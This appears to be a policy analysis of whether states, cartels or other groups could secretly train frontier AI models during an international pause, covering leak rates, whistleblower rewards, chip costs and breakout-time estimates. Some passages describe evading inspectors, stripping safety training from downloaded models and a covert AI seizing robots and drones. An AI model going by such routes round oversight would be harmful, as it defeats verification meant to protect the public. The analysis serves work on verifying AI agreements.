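The estimated rate for Biopreparat also depends on how many people are counted. One major defection in 15 years among 30,000 people is about 0.0002% per person per year, half of Grimes's lowest rate. If only 1,000 of them knew enough to expose the programme, the rate would be about 0.007%. At that rate, a group of 500 would have about a 6% chance of being exposed within two years.

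There is also a bias in the other direction. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that studying only the secrets that came out can't show how often secrets fail. Grimes acknowledges that this could make the estimated rates too high. Hagen adds that many conspiracies need to stay secret only until they have achieved their purpose, which is also true of a race to superintelligence.

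### Vetting, fear and loyalty

The formula treats each person's decision as independent, but people on the same project share the same guards, the same government and often the same beliefs. Suppose a project is equally likely to have good or bad security, and each person's yearly chance of exposing it is 0.01% with good security and 0.19% with bad. The average is still 0.1%, but the chance that 500 people expose the project within two years falls from 63% to about 47%, because a project with good security has a 90% chance of staying secret.

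Vetting lowers the rate at which insiders expose the project, but it also shrinks the pool of recruits. A project that needs 100 of the world's few hundred best researchers can't be as selective as one that needs 100 competent engineers. Fear deters people who have already decided the work is wrong, especially if the state can punish their families. Loyalty may be stronger than either vetting or fear, especially among staff who believe a rival is cheating.

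Shared circumstances can also lead many people to talk at once. A serious accident or a change of government might persuade a whole team that the project is too dangerous to continue. Scher suggests that world leaders publicly declare that working on a covert project is a serious offence, even if a superior orders it. A state that made such a declaration and then ran a covert project would give its own staff a reason to doubt it.

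People other than researchers could also expose a hidden site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists construction workers, maintenance and security staff, chip and energy suppliers, and people in finance and procurement. Many of them would know nothing about the research, but under a pause, the address of an undeclared data centre would be enough for an inspector to check against the register. The people running a project could tell these workers that the site was a lawful classified facility, but that story would fail if one of them mentioned the site to an inspector.

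For 500 people over two years, the FBI rate and the adjusted Biopreparat rate give a chance of exposure of roughly 6% to 22%. That is well below the 63% in the first example and below the 32% that deters cheating in Gan's model of an agreement. Combined with other methods, insiders could still raise the chance of detection above 32%. If satellites, chip records and intelligence agencies together had a 20% chance of finding the project, and insiders independently had a 20% chance of exposing it, the combined chance would be 36%.

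### Making it easier to talk

Governments can try to get more insiders to come forward. Scher's model for financial rewards is the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which offers whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A secret state project would produce no fine to share, so the other countries in the agreement would have to fund the reward. They could afford to be generous, since $100 million would be about 3% of the 2025 price of 100,000 H100s. To discourage false accusations, they could pay only after independently confirming a report.

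Money is of little use to a whistleblower who expects to be arrested. The MIRI draft would require countries in the agreement to offer whistleblowers and their families asylum, travel documents and help in leaving safely. It would also cancel any confidentiality contract that forbids whistleblowing, and treat retaliation as a violation of the agreement. These protections would be most useful to people who can leave their country, but a state could stop its most important researchers from travelling.

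The draft also provides for confidential and anonymous reporting channels. Ordinary encryption may not be enough, because a state could film its staff or tamper with their computers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore proposes that employers regularly send relevant staff to an office that the inspectors control. Every visit would be the same length, so a whistleblower wouldn't stand out. Staff could also check what their employer had declared about their work, and might spot a false declaration even if they hadn't known of a violation.

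Regular visits would work best at declared companies, where auditors may already be present. A state wouldn't offer interviews with the staff of a project it denied having. Inspectors could still ask to interview well-known researchers, and a refusal or an inconsistent story would be a reason to investigate further. But the MIRI draft allows a researcher's home country to oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, and few people would accuse their government with an official watching. Polygraphs wouldn't solve this problem, because scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* doesn't recommend developing better lie detectors, because governments could abuse them.

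All these measures should work better against companies and small groups than against states, as Rahman concluded about whistleblower rewards.

Whistleblower Network News' *Congress Introduces “Urgently Needed” AI Whistleblower Bill* notes that U.S. nuclear and airline workers who report safety problems have specific legal protections that AI workers lack. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill before Congress, would protect current and former employees who report violations of the law or a failure to respond to substantial dangers from AI, according to *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025). The senators were concerned that severance and non-disclosure agreements discourage AI companies' staff from going to the government.

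The bill has supporters from both parties, and the Office of Senator Chuck Grassley's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups have endorsed it. But the latest action listed on WTFVote's bill-tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, is its referral to a Senate committee on 15 May 2025, the day it was introduced. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

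Even if it passes, the law would mainly help people at American companies who report to American authorities. Someone who exposed a secret government project to a foreign inspector would need treaty protection, and might still face treason charges at home.

### When AI does the research

All of these methods become weaker as AI systems take over researchers' work, because fewer people are left to talk. If automation cut a project's staff from 500 to 50, the chance of exposure in the first example would fall from 63% to 10%. To restore the 63% chance, each remaining person would have to be ten times as likely to talk, but the project could choose those 50 for their loyalty.

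Some jobs would probably take longer to automate than research. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says that people may still lead organisations, oversee AI systems, and build and maintain data centres. A large site would still need frequent repairs by hand. Automation may therefore replace the researchers who understand a project before it replaces the technicians who know where it is. Governments also have a reason to agree on a pause early, while a covert project would still need many human experts.

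*Verifying International Agreements on AI* also raises the possibility of AI whistleblowers. An agreement could require developers to train AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A covert project could try to remove this behaviour, but the people who did so would know about the violation and might report it themselves. The training offers less protection if a project starts from a model that never received it. Even a trained model could not report anything from a data centre with no outside connection unless a member of staff passed on the message.

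## Whether criminals and other non-state groups could train a frontier model

Unlike a state, a drug cartel or a cult can't order researchers to work for it or close the airspace above its buildings. To train a frontier model in secret, it would need money, chips, skilled people, a safe site and enough time. The richest criminal groups could probably find the money, but chips and skilled people would be much harder to get without a state's help.

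Using an existing model is far cheaper than training a new one, and a pause on training would leave people with the weights they have already downloaded.

### What a frontier model costs

Epoch AI estimates that Google's Omaha data centre cost $9.0 billion for 199,000 H100-equivalents, or about $45,000 each. At that price, 10,000 H100-equivalents would cost about $450 million, excluding staff and power. They could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about ten months. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, a 2025 model, used somewhat less computing than that.

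The price of computing power is falling quickly as chips improve. Epoch AI estimates that each of Google's Omaha data center buildings costs about $3.0 billion, but the first holds 40,000 H100-equivalents ($75,000 each) and the third holds 111,000 ($27,000 each). With the newest chips, 10,000 H100-equivalents might cost $270 million. A criminal group would probably pay more than Google because it would have to buy from smugglers.

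Estimates of what the leading companies spend on a model vary widely, mainly because they cover different things. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, uses Epoch AI's database to estimate that the most expensive training run up to July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4's. That figure covers only hardware and energy for the final run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million of it on the final runs of released models. The rest went on things like experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models.

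A group that copied proven methods could skip some of the experiments. Denain and Wu looked for this effect in two smaller Chinese developers, which disclosed their spending when they listed on the stock market. MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing in a year, with about 23% going to final runs, compared with 10% at OpenAI. Z.ai spent $216 million, with 12% going to final runs. Three companies are too few to establish how much a latecomer saves, but MiniMax and Z.ai built competitive models on budgets that a large criminal group could match. Unlike a criminal group, though, both companies could rent chips and hire staff openly.

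The leading companies now spend far more. Anthropic reportedly spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's total bill for computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing for 2026. The last two figures also cover the cost of serving customers. No criminal group could keep up with this spending, but under a pause it would not have to, because the frontier would stop advancing.

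Staff are a large expense too. In an older study, Epoch AI found that research staff accounted for 29–49% of the cost of developing a model and energy for only 2–6%.

### Which groups could pay

The table shows how many H100-equivalents various criminal incomes would buy at $45,000 each if the recipients spent nothing on anything else.

| Income | Amount | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Drug trafficking into and through Mexico, yearly average for 2015–2018 | $12.1 billion | 270,000 |
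| Prince Group's alleged fraud income, 2018 | $11 billion | 240,000 |
| North Korea's cryptocurrency thefts, 2025 | $2 billion | 44,000 |
| All ransomware payments, 2025 | $820 million | 18,000 |
| The Akira ransomware group, yearly average for 2023–2025 | $95 million | 2,100 |

The drug figure comes from *Illicit financial flows related to cross-border drug trafficking*, a summary of estimates by the UN Office on Drugs and Crime. It ranges from $8 billion to $17 billion and covers every group trafficking heroin, cocaine and methamphetamine in Mexico. A single cartel would receive only part of this and would have to pay suppliers, smugglers and corrupt officials first. Even so, 5% of the total would buy more than 10,000 H100-equivalents.

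Most ransomware gangs, which lock up victims' computers and demand payment, are much too poor to train a frontier model. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* puts that year's total at $820 million, which researchers expect to revise to about $900 million as they trace more payments. The FBI estimates that the Akira gang took about $244 million between March 2023 and September 2025. At that rate, it would need almost five years' income to pay for 10,000 H100-equivalents. SC Media reports that the Clop gang has extorted more than $500 million since 2021.

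Online fraud may pay much better. The US Department of Justice's indictment *United States of America against Chen Zhi* (2025) alleges that Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate founded by Chen, secretly ran at least ten compounds where trafficked workers defrauded people around the world. It also alleges that an executive boasted of earning over $30 million a day in 2018, which would be about $11 billion a year. The boast is poor evidence of what the company earned, and prosecutors still have to prove the charges.

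Prince Group also shows how a criminal group can lose its money. The US Department of Justice's *Chairman of Prince Group Indicted for Operating Cambodian Forced Labor Scam Compounds* reports that the US government had taken custody of 127,271 bitcoin, then worth about $15 billion, from the alleged schemes. That sum would have bought more than 300,000 H100-equivalents.

### The argument about drug cartels

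A reader objected to MIRI's post on covert projects by asking how anyone would stop a Latin American drug cartel from building superintelligence. The reader argued that cartels have plenty of money and an interest in unusual technology and weapons, and that governments have never defeated them for long. A prohibition would leave many AI chips without a legal use, and a surprising number of researchers might defect. If everyone else had stopped, a cartel might see a chance to gain a decisive advantage over governments. The reader thought the only alternative might be to recognise cartels as something like states and bring them into the agreement, which would be a lot to ask.

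MIRI's researcher replied that this was a real problem and that cartels were an interesting case study, but disagreed about how easily they could get chips and recruit experts. Under MIRI's draft, owners could keep using their chips to run existing models at monitored sites, so the chips would still have a legal market. Governments would also crack down on smuggling, much as they try to keep nuclear weapons materials from terrorists. Few people know how to build a frontier model, and although some might join a cartel, the researcher expected social pressure and government action to deter most of them.

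Whether criminals could buy spare chips depends on the design of the pause. If an agreement shut down most AI data centres, some owners would be tempted to sell their idle chips. The MIRI draft gives owners a reason to keep their chips, and an inspector would notice if 10,000 went missing from a declared site. A cartel could more easily get chips that were already undeclared when the agreement began. Smugglers have moved hundreds of thousands of chips into China, so a stock large enough for a cartel may well exist. But a state that had hidden chips for its own project would have little reason to sell them.

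Neither side offers evidence on how many researchers would defect. But recruiting would be risky for the cartel, because it would have to approach people who could report it. Scher suggests sting operations, in which investigators pose as recruiters for a covert project to catch willing researchers, or as customers to catch chip owners willing to rent or sell. Fake offers would also give researchers and chip owners reason to distrust real ones.

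MIRI's follow-up post deals mainly with countries outside the agreement, but the rules it describes would also apply to people working for a cartel. Citizens and companies of member countries could not fund, teach, equip or otherwise help banned research anywhere in the world, and researchers who moved abroad to do it would risk arrest. Funded jobs for former AI developers would also make them more expensive to hire away.

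A cartel could try kidnapping researchers instead. Forced labour allegedly worked for Prince Group because its workers followed scripts and a supervisor could count the money they brought in. Most experiments in AI research fail even when everyone wants them to succeed, so a supervisor who didn't understand the work could not easily tell an honest failure from sabotage.

The cartel's motive for training a frontier model is also doubtful. Cartels have built semi-submersible boats to carry cocaine, but one can pay for itself in a single trip. A model might take years to produce anything, and a cartel that mainly wanted help with hacking or money laundering could use one that already exists.

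### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the best-known example of a private group that had money and scientists and wanted to cause mass destruction. In the early 1990s it had tens of thousands of followers, including science graduates from leading universities, and by some estimates it had as much as $1 billion. Its chemical weapons programme is commonly said to have cost about $30 million and employed around 80 people.

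Aum's biological weapons failed. The cult tried to make botulinum toxin, and in 1993 it sprayed anthrax from the roof of a building in Tokyo, but it had used a harmless vaccine strain and no one is known to have died. Its chemists did better with the nerve agent sarin. They built a plant to make about 70 tonnes of it, but the plant leaked and never worked as planned. They still made enough in smaller batches for attacks in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995, which together killed about 20 people and injured thousands.

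The police had clues well before the subway attack. Neighbours complained about fumes from Aum's compound in July 1994, and investigators later found traces of sarin by-products in the soil nearby. They did not raid the compound until two days after the attack. Police might respond faster under a pause, since an undeclared data centre would be illegal whatever its owner said it was for, but Aum's case shows that they do not always act as soon as they have evidence.

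Aum's failures suggest that money and educated staff can't replace practical experience, which favours MIRI's side of the cartel argument. Its partial success is less relevant to AI, because a small amount of impure sarin can still kill people, while a group that trains a model badly may end up with something worse than it could have downloaded for free. The precedent would become less reassuring if AI systems could do research, because a group could then copy some of the expertise that Aum lacked.

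### Secret mining and stolen cloud computing

Criminals already run large computing sites to mine cryptocurrency. According to the US Department of Justice, Prince Group's founder laundered money through mining companies in Laos, Texas and China, including one that was for a time the sixth-largest bitcoin miner in the world. The companies apparently looked like ordinary businesses to outsiders, and the alleged crime lay in where the money came from.

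Cryptocurrency miners who steal electricity are easier to catch than those who pay for it. In 2021 police in the English Midlands raided a building that they thought was a cannabis farm, partly because a drone had detected a lot of heat, and found about 100 mining machines running on stolen power. Malaysia's national power company found nearly 14,000 premises stealing electricity for mining between 2020 and 2025, and put its losses at about $1.1 billion. Many of these sites must have run for some time before anyone noticed. An AI project that paid its bills would leave investigators no gap between power supplied and power paid for.

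Mining is a poor guide to whether criminals could meet the other requirements. A miner can buy a machine, plug it in and start earning, and if it breaks, the other machines keep working. Bitcoin machines are also too specialised to train AI models. Mining is therefore evidence that criminals could house and power thousands of chips, but not that they could train a frontier model on them.

A group might avoid owning chips by defrauding a cloud provider. In 2021 an American named Charles Parks used false company names to get more than $3.5 million of computing from two providers, which he used to mine cryptocurrency and never paid for. He was sentenced in 2025 to a year and a day in prison. Denain and Wu assume that an hour on an H800, a version of the H100 made for China, costs $1.50–3.00. At those prices and 40% utilisation, $3.5 million would buy about 2–3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is two to three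 times the MIRI draft's limit but only a few per cent of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5.

The fraud would be harder to repeat under a pause. Parks had to deceive only his providers, who wanted more customers. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would also check what the providers' chips were doing, no matter who had rented them.

### Criminals under a state's protection

For about ten years, Prince Group allegedly relied more on protection than on secrecy. Its compounds had high walls, barbed wire and dormitories for large numbers of workers, so people nearby could hardly have missed them. The indictment alleges that executives bribed officials in several countries to warn them of police raids. It also alleges that the founder's ledgers recorded hundreds of millions of dollars in reimbursements for bribes and luxury purchases, including a $3 million yacht for a senior foreign official.

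The same methods could protect a data centre from the local police, but they would probably not hide a site with 10,000 H100s from satellites.

Protection can also end suddenly. Zhang (2026), in *China charges alleged scam kingpin Chen Zhi with intentional injury*, reports that Cambodia extradited Prince Group's founder to China in January 2026, about three months after the US charges became public. Under a pause, other governments would probably press a host government harder over a suspected superintelligence project than over fraud. A host that resisted would take on most of the risks of running its own covert project, although it could still deny responsibility.

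### North Korea

North Korea funds itself partly by crime but has a state's territory, army and power stations. The research firm Chainalysis estimates that North Korean hackers stole about $2 billion in 2025, roughly 59% of all the cryptocurrency stolen that year (Garcia 2025, *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto*). If North Korea could spend all of it on chips at $45,000 each, it would have about 44,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a training run of 10^26 FLOP in around two months or 10^27 FLOP in under two years.

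It would get fewer in practice. Laundering stolen cryptocurrency costs money, smugglers would charge a premium, and the government has other uses for the proceeds. The site would also need almost 60 megawatts in a country with chronic power shortages. A determined government could probably overcome these obstacles, since it would have no domestic police or press to worry about.

North Korea has few people with experience of frontier AI, but its hackers might be able to steal algorithms or weights. It has also placed many IT workers in foreign companies under false identities, which could give it insider access.

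MIRI cites North Korea as an example of how the world can treat a country that defies an agreement on dangerous technology. After North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and developed nuclear weapons, most of the world imposed crippling sanctions on it. The example supports the claim that defiance can be severely punished, but not that punishment is enough to prevent it, because North Korea kept its weapons. MIRI's better argument is that North Korea has its own uranium but can't make advanced AI chips, so it would depend on those it could buy or steal from abroad.

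The danger would be greater if a country with many chips helped North Korea. MIRI warns that members of an agreement might secretly move forbidden research to countries outside it. In that case, North Korea could provide a closed site while its partner supplied the chips and researchers. North Korea's own income would hardly matter, and enforcers would face a state-backed project of the kind discussed in earlier sections.

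### Wealthy individuals and believers

A billionaire could pay for 10,000 H100-equivalents without laundering money. One who owned a technology company might also have the staff, and might be able to buy chips openly before a pause and then not declare them. But the purchase records would still exist, and a well-known investor who had bought $450 million of AI hardware would be among the first people inspectors visited. Governments can also freeze a billionaire's fortune, and a billionaire has no territory to retreat to without a state's protection.

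Groups that believe they have a duty to build superintelligence might not need to pay their members much, and the members' loyalty could make leaks less likely. But Scher points out that people who carry on for ideological reasons may publish their findings or organise events, so enforcers could find some of them by reading public research. A group that avoided publicity would lose a way to attract recruits and outside help. Even if it discovered a useful algorithm, it would need a richer partner to train a frontier model.

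### Using weights that are already public

These groups don't have to train a frontier model to use a powerful one. A site with 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, can run a model the size of DeepSeek-V3. Modifying a model can be cheaper. At the rental prices above, post-training with 10^23 FLOP, the most that the MIRI draft allows for an older model, would cost about $105,000–210,000. The Record gives the median ransomware payment in 2025 as $59,565, so two to four payments of that size would cover it.

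Downloadable models are not far behind the best ones. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, was four to seven months behind the leading closed models on hacking tasks. Its earlier tests had found a gap of six to ten months. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the gap at six to seven months in October for a newer version, GLM-5.3. CAISI, a US government AI testing body, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable downloadable model for hacking when it came out, but rated it significantly below the strongest closed American models. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that users can remove these safeguards from downloaded models.

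AI's effect on crime so far is unclear. Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos surveyed US adults in June and September 2026 and found no detectable increase in the share who had experienced a cyber incident. The polls covered individuals, so they would miss most attacks on companies. The Record reports that the number of claimed ransomware attacks grew by 50% in 2025 while total payments fell slightly, but it does not establish how much of the growth was due to AI.

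A pause would stop developers from releasing better open models, though it could not recall those already published. Without a pause, a criminal group that can't afford to train a frontier model only has to wait about half a year for someone to publish one nearly as good. Most non-state groups are therefore more likely to get stronger AI from continued open development than from a secret project of their own.

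## How far a hidden project could get before it is found

Governments are better placed than criminals to train a frontier model in secret, so the secrecy argument is mainly about them. How much a hidden state project threatens a pause depends on its breakout time, which is how long it would need to build the kind of system the pause is meant to prevent. Arms-control experts use the same term for the time a country would need to make enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb, which they can estimate from the number and type of its centrifuges. Nobody knows how much work remains before superintelligence, so estimates of breakout time for AI depend on models of AI progress.

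### What breakout time depends on

Enforcers can limit a hidden project's computing power more directly than its other inputs. A project with more chips can train larger models, test more ideas and run more copies of any AI system that helps with research. The starting model matters too, because a project with a copy of the best model's weights can skip the work of producing them.

Better algorithms, including those copied from outside, act like extra chips. A model of AI progress published by Open Philanthropy, a philanthropic funder, expresses this as

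effective compute = software efficiency × physical compute

Better software reduces the number of chips a project needs. For example, one FLOP with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software. After a gain of that size, a project with 500,000 H100s could do what used to take five million.

Breakout time also depends on how much AI already speeds up research. In the Plan A scenario, AI makes AI research only about 1.2 times as fast in 2027, so a hidden project would still need many human experts. It would need fewer as AI took over more of the work.

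### Plan A's estimate

One branch of the Plan A scenario follows a covert Chinese project. In the online discussion of the plan, the AI Futures Project gives this project about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25% of the roughly 200 million in the world at the start of 2029. The deal takes full effect in early 2030. A reader calculated that the project would match top human experts around 2043 and reach superintelligence around 2044, and the planners did not dispute the dates in their reply. *Introducing Plan A* likewise puts the time at "somewhere north of a decade".

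The figure of 500,000 chips is an assumption, and not an especially cautious one. It is a third of the planners' own median estimate of what China could divert, and less than the 660,000 chips that Epoch AI thinks smugglers had moved to China by the end of 2025. *Introducing Plan A* bases its estimate of a decade on a hidden stock of 1.5% of the world's chips, or three million in 2029. "North of a decade" is vague enough to cover both cases, but a project with six times as many chips ought to finish years earlier.

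The estimate also assumes that monitors would notice if the covert project used the strong AI systems in declared data centres for its research, that nobody steals the weights of those systems, and that algorithms improve slowly.

The planners estimate around a 10% chance that a covert project matches top human experts before 2040 without being detected. They had different intuitions about covert projects while writing the plan and remain very uncertain. They worry more about the deal itself. Friedman cites their estimate of a roughly 48% chance that it collapses or is seriously impaired within ten years. If that happened, a hidden project could continue in the open, building on whatever progress it had made.

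### Can one year's work take ten years?

In the scenario, developers reach superintelligence in about 2031 if nobody slows down, so a pause in early 2030 interrupts the race roughly a year before the end. One reader who worked out these dates was baffled that a covert project would need more than ten years to do one year's work, especially when Plan A requires the declared companies to publish their methods.

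The AI Futures Project replied that computing power is a key driver of progress and that the covert project has very little of it. Before the deal, about half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents would be used for AI research and development. A project with 500,000 chips would need much longer to run the experiments that this computing power could run in a year, or would have to run far fewer of them.

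The 0.25% figure exaggerates the gap, though, because no single company has all the world's chips. In an earlier post, the AI Futures Project estimated that Google had about 15% of the world's advanced computing and OpenAI 5–10%, and argued that the relevant amount is what a single project has. The planners say a covert project would have about one-thirtieth of the computing that a leading company had before the deal. If the covert project has 500,000 chips, the leading company would have had 15 million, or 7.5% of the world total.

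A simple formula shows how much depends on the link between chips and progress:

breakout time = time the leader still needed × (leader's compute ÷ hidden compute)^a

A project with a thirtieth of the chips takes 30 times as long if *a* is 1, and the same time if *a* is 0. The table assumes that the leader had 15 million chips and needed one more year. It is much simpler than the planners' model.

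| Hidden H100-equivalents | a = 1 | a = 0.7 | a = 0.5 | a = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 30 years | 11 years | 5.5 years | 2.8 years |
| 1.5 million | 10 years | 5 years | 3.2 years | 2 years |
| 3 million | 5 years | 3.1 years | 2.2 years | 1.6 years |

So one year's work could take more than a decade, but only if the hidden stock of chips is small and progress depends heavily on computing. With 500,000 chips, a would have to be nearly 0.8 for the project to take the scenario's 14 years. With the same a and the planners' median of 1.5 million chips, it would take about six years.

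The formula doesn't account for the chips that a company that kept racing would have added during its final year, which would make the work harder to reproduce with a small stock. It also leaves out the ten years of better methods, and perhaps the newly diverted chips, that would help a covert project.

DeepSeek's progress suggests that a developer's share of computing power is an imperfect guide to how far it can get. The same AI Futures Project post puts DeepSeek's share of the world's advanced computing at barely 1%, yet it has built models close to the state of the art. But DeepSeek could copy methods that others had already proved, while a covert project would eventually have to go beyond what it could copy.

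### Published methods and sudden gains in efficiency

Suppose a covert project never gets another chip but receives every improvement in algorithms. If efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, the project matches one that had k times as much computing after

t = log k ÷ log g

The table uses the planners' 30-fold gap and a 300-fold gap. The larger gap applies if superintelligence needs ten times as much effective compute as the leader had when the pause began. The factor of ten is only an illustration.

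| Yearly gain in efficiency | 30-fold gap | 300-fold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (historical rate) | 3 years | 5 years |
| 1.7 | 6 years | 11 years |
| 1.5 | 8 years | 14 years |
| 1.2 | 19 years | 31 years |

At the historical rate of algorithmic progress, a covert project would need much less than a decade even with the larger gap, so Plan A's estimate depends on slowing that progress. For this reason, the planners want declared companies to improve their models mainly by adding chips, because algorithms, unlike chips, spread to covert projects. They also expect companies to invest less in discoveries that they have to publish. But one of the planners has conceded that regulation, more than transparency, would have to cause most of the slowdown.

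A participant in the AI Futures Project discussion doubted that regulators could slow algorithmic progress more than twofold. In his example, an Indian company publishes too little about a technique that seems to make its model smarter. The American regulator has 200 staff and many other complaints to deal with, and by the time it has talked to its Indian counterpart, companies elsewhere have copied the technique. A twofold slowdown would correspond roughly to the second row of the table.

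These times could be too short, because some improvements are hard to copy. A huge library of training tasks can't fit in a short paper the way a new model design can, and some methods are tied to particular hardware. The research on small-scale experiments found that other improvements save much more in large training runs than in small ones. One participant estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale.

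A sudden gain would be harder to plan for. The transformer cut the computing needed about sevenfold. Two more discoveries of that size would cut it about 50-fold, enough to close the 30-fold gap without smaller gains. Another participant expected researchers to find and publish an algorithm so efficient that modest hardware could run a superhuman AI. By one rough estimate, the human brain does about as many operations per second as a single H100. If that is right, a covert project already has enough hardware to run hundreds of thousands of human-like minds and lacks only the algorithm.

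The planners answer that such jumps are rare, and that people have thought about brain-like designs for a long time without success. They see no reason why Plan A would make a jump more likely. That is a good argument about any single year, but the chance adds up over a long pause. A discovery with a 1% chance each year has about a 10% chance within ten years and a 26% chance within thirty.

Counting chips would help little after such a discovery. *Introducing Plan A* warns that once university-grade hardware can train a dangerous AI, any agreement between rival countries would have to rely on trust, since anyone could be hiding a few supercomputers. It considers this a separate reason to finish the work of a slowdown within a few decades, even if no covert project exists. Keeping the algorithm secret might not preserve the agreement either. A participant pointed out that if American and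 Chinese officials monitored each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of the discovery, and each could then run the algorithm in secret. The agreement would survive only if each government feared the technology enough to hold back, even knowing that the other might not.

### Starting late, or from a stolen model

The planners think covert projects would be much more worrying if the deal began after AI could do all the coding in AI research. Their scenario starts about a year before that, and they would prefer to start earlier.

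The later a pause starts, the less time a covert project would need to reach superintelligence. Under the formula for breakout time, a project with 500,000 hidden chips and an a of 0.7 needs 11 years if the leader was a year from superintelligence when work stopped, less than three years if the leader was three months away, and about 11 months if the leader was one month away. With a late start, the most capable models would also already exist, so there would be more weights worth stealing.

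Theft could shorten breakout time even under a deal that began early. In the covert branch of the scenario, the project takes about 13 years to reach the level of top human experts and about one more year to reach superintelligence. But the declared companies reach the expert level in the mid-2030s, so a project that stole one of their models then could skip much of the wait. The step to superintelligence might take longer than a year in that case, because the project would have worse methods in 2035 than in 2043.

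*Introducing Plan A* describes protections against this kind of theft. Connections out of the data centres would be so slow that copying the weights would take decades, and guards would search people for storage devices as they entered and left. The estimate of more than ten years therefore depends on these measures as well as the chip count.

### The chance of finishing before discovery

Breakout time can be combined with the chance of detection. If inspectors have the same chance d of discovering a project each year, the chance that it stays hidden for T years is

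(1 − d)^T

If a hidden project has a 20% chance of being found each year, it has a 64% chance of finishing undetected if it needs two years and an 11% chance if it needs ten.

| Time needed | 5% a year | 20% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 95% | 80% | 50% |
| 2 years | 90% | 64% | 25% |
| 5 years | 77% | 33% | 3% |
| 10 years | 60% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 14 years | 49% | 4% | 0.006% |

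If a hidden project has a 5% chance of being discovered each year, even a ten-year project will probably finish undetected. At 50%, a ten-year project is almost certain to be found before it finishes, but a two-year project still has a one in four chance of finishing. Slowing a project down is most valuable when inspectors are at least moderately good at finding it, and good detection can't fully make up for a very short breakout time.

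The planners' figure of 10% for a covert project before 2040 doesn't imply that they expect a 20% yearly chance of discovery, even though it resembles the figure in the middle column. In their scenario, the project usually isn't finished by 2040 even if it stays hidden.

It is also unrealistic to assume a constant chance of discovery. A project may be most exposed at the beginning, when it has to divert chips, prepare a site and recruit staff. After that, a well-run site might attract little attention for years. But some risks grow over time. A participant in the Plan A discussion noted that new leaders and staff might change their minds or leak, that attitudes to hiding chips might harden, and that intelligence agencies would keep accumulating evidence. The planners expect reliable lie detectors and better verification technology to make them very confident by 2040 that no covert project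 exists. They are less sure about detection without that technology, but still think a project of 500,000 chips would very likely be found.

As with leaks, uncertainty about how well a particular state can hide a project also matters. Suppose a project's yearly chance of discovery stays the same over time and is equally likely to be 5% or 35%. The average is 20%, but the project is almost three times as likely to stay hidden for ten years as it would be if the yearly chance were known to be 20%.

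| Yearly chance of discovery | Hidden after 2 years | Hidden after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% throughout | 64% | 11% |
| 40% in the first year, then 5% | 57% | 38% |
| 5% for five years, then 35% | 90% | 9% |
| Either 5% or 35% throughout, equally likely | 66% | 31% |

In the last case, the badly hidden projects tend to be found early. A project that has survived for five years has an 87% chance of being well hidden, and its chance of being found in the sixth year is only about 9%. Several years without a discovery are therefore good evidence that no badly hidden project exists, but much weaker evidence against a well-hidden one.

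These figures also assume that discovery stops the project at once. The CIA took three years to go from its first suspicions about Fordow to high confidence. With the same delay and a 20% yearly chance of arousing suspicion, a two-year project would always finish before it was stopped, and a ten-year project's chance of finishing would rise from 11% to 21%.

### A full halt compared with a managed slowdown

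Under a managed slowdown, declared projects keep improving, so a covert project has to keep up with them. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about Plan A, report that a project on smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with declared projects. A government with a slightly better secret model would also face rivals with far more computing power to run their own models. Under a full halt, declared models stop improving, and any covert project that continues to improve will eventually pass them.

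The AI Futures Project illustrates the danger with a scenario in which the world has dismantled its chip industry, but negotiators in 2040 still can't agree on how to restart AI development safely. By then, a covert project with 100,000 chips has made its algorithms 10 to 100 times more efficient than they were in 2030. It is a few years from fully automating AI research and might have superintelligence a few years after that.

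The project's effective compute would then equal that of one to ten million chips running 2030 methods, which approaches the 15 million of a leading company before the deal. But wear could reduce the project's 100,000 chips to about 25,000 by 2040, with effective compute equal to that of 250,000 to 2.5 million chips. The scenario is therefore plausible at the high end of the planners' range, or if the project can replace its chips.

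The participant who had proposed dismantling the industry was less worried. He thought espionage had a more than 70% chance of exposing such a project, and that countries serious enough to destroy their own chip factories would then bomb it. He gave no time limit, but a 70% chance over ten years would be about 11% a year if the yearly chance were constant.

He also argued that a secret lead would be harder to use after a halt, because a covert AI that needed robots, weapons factories and more chips would have to build them where others could see. In Plan A's world, by contrast, huge data centres, a robot economy and drone armies already exist, and a smarter AI might only need to seize a few per cent of them. The argument is strong if power comes from physical industry, but weaker if an AI could do its damage by hacking or by designing a weapon that a small laboratory could make.

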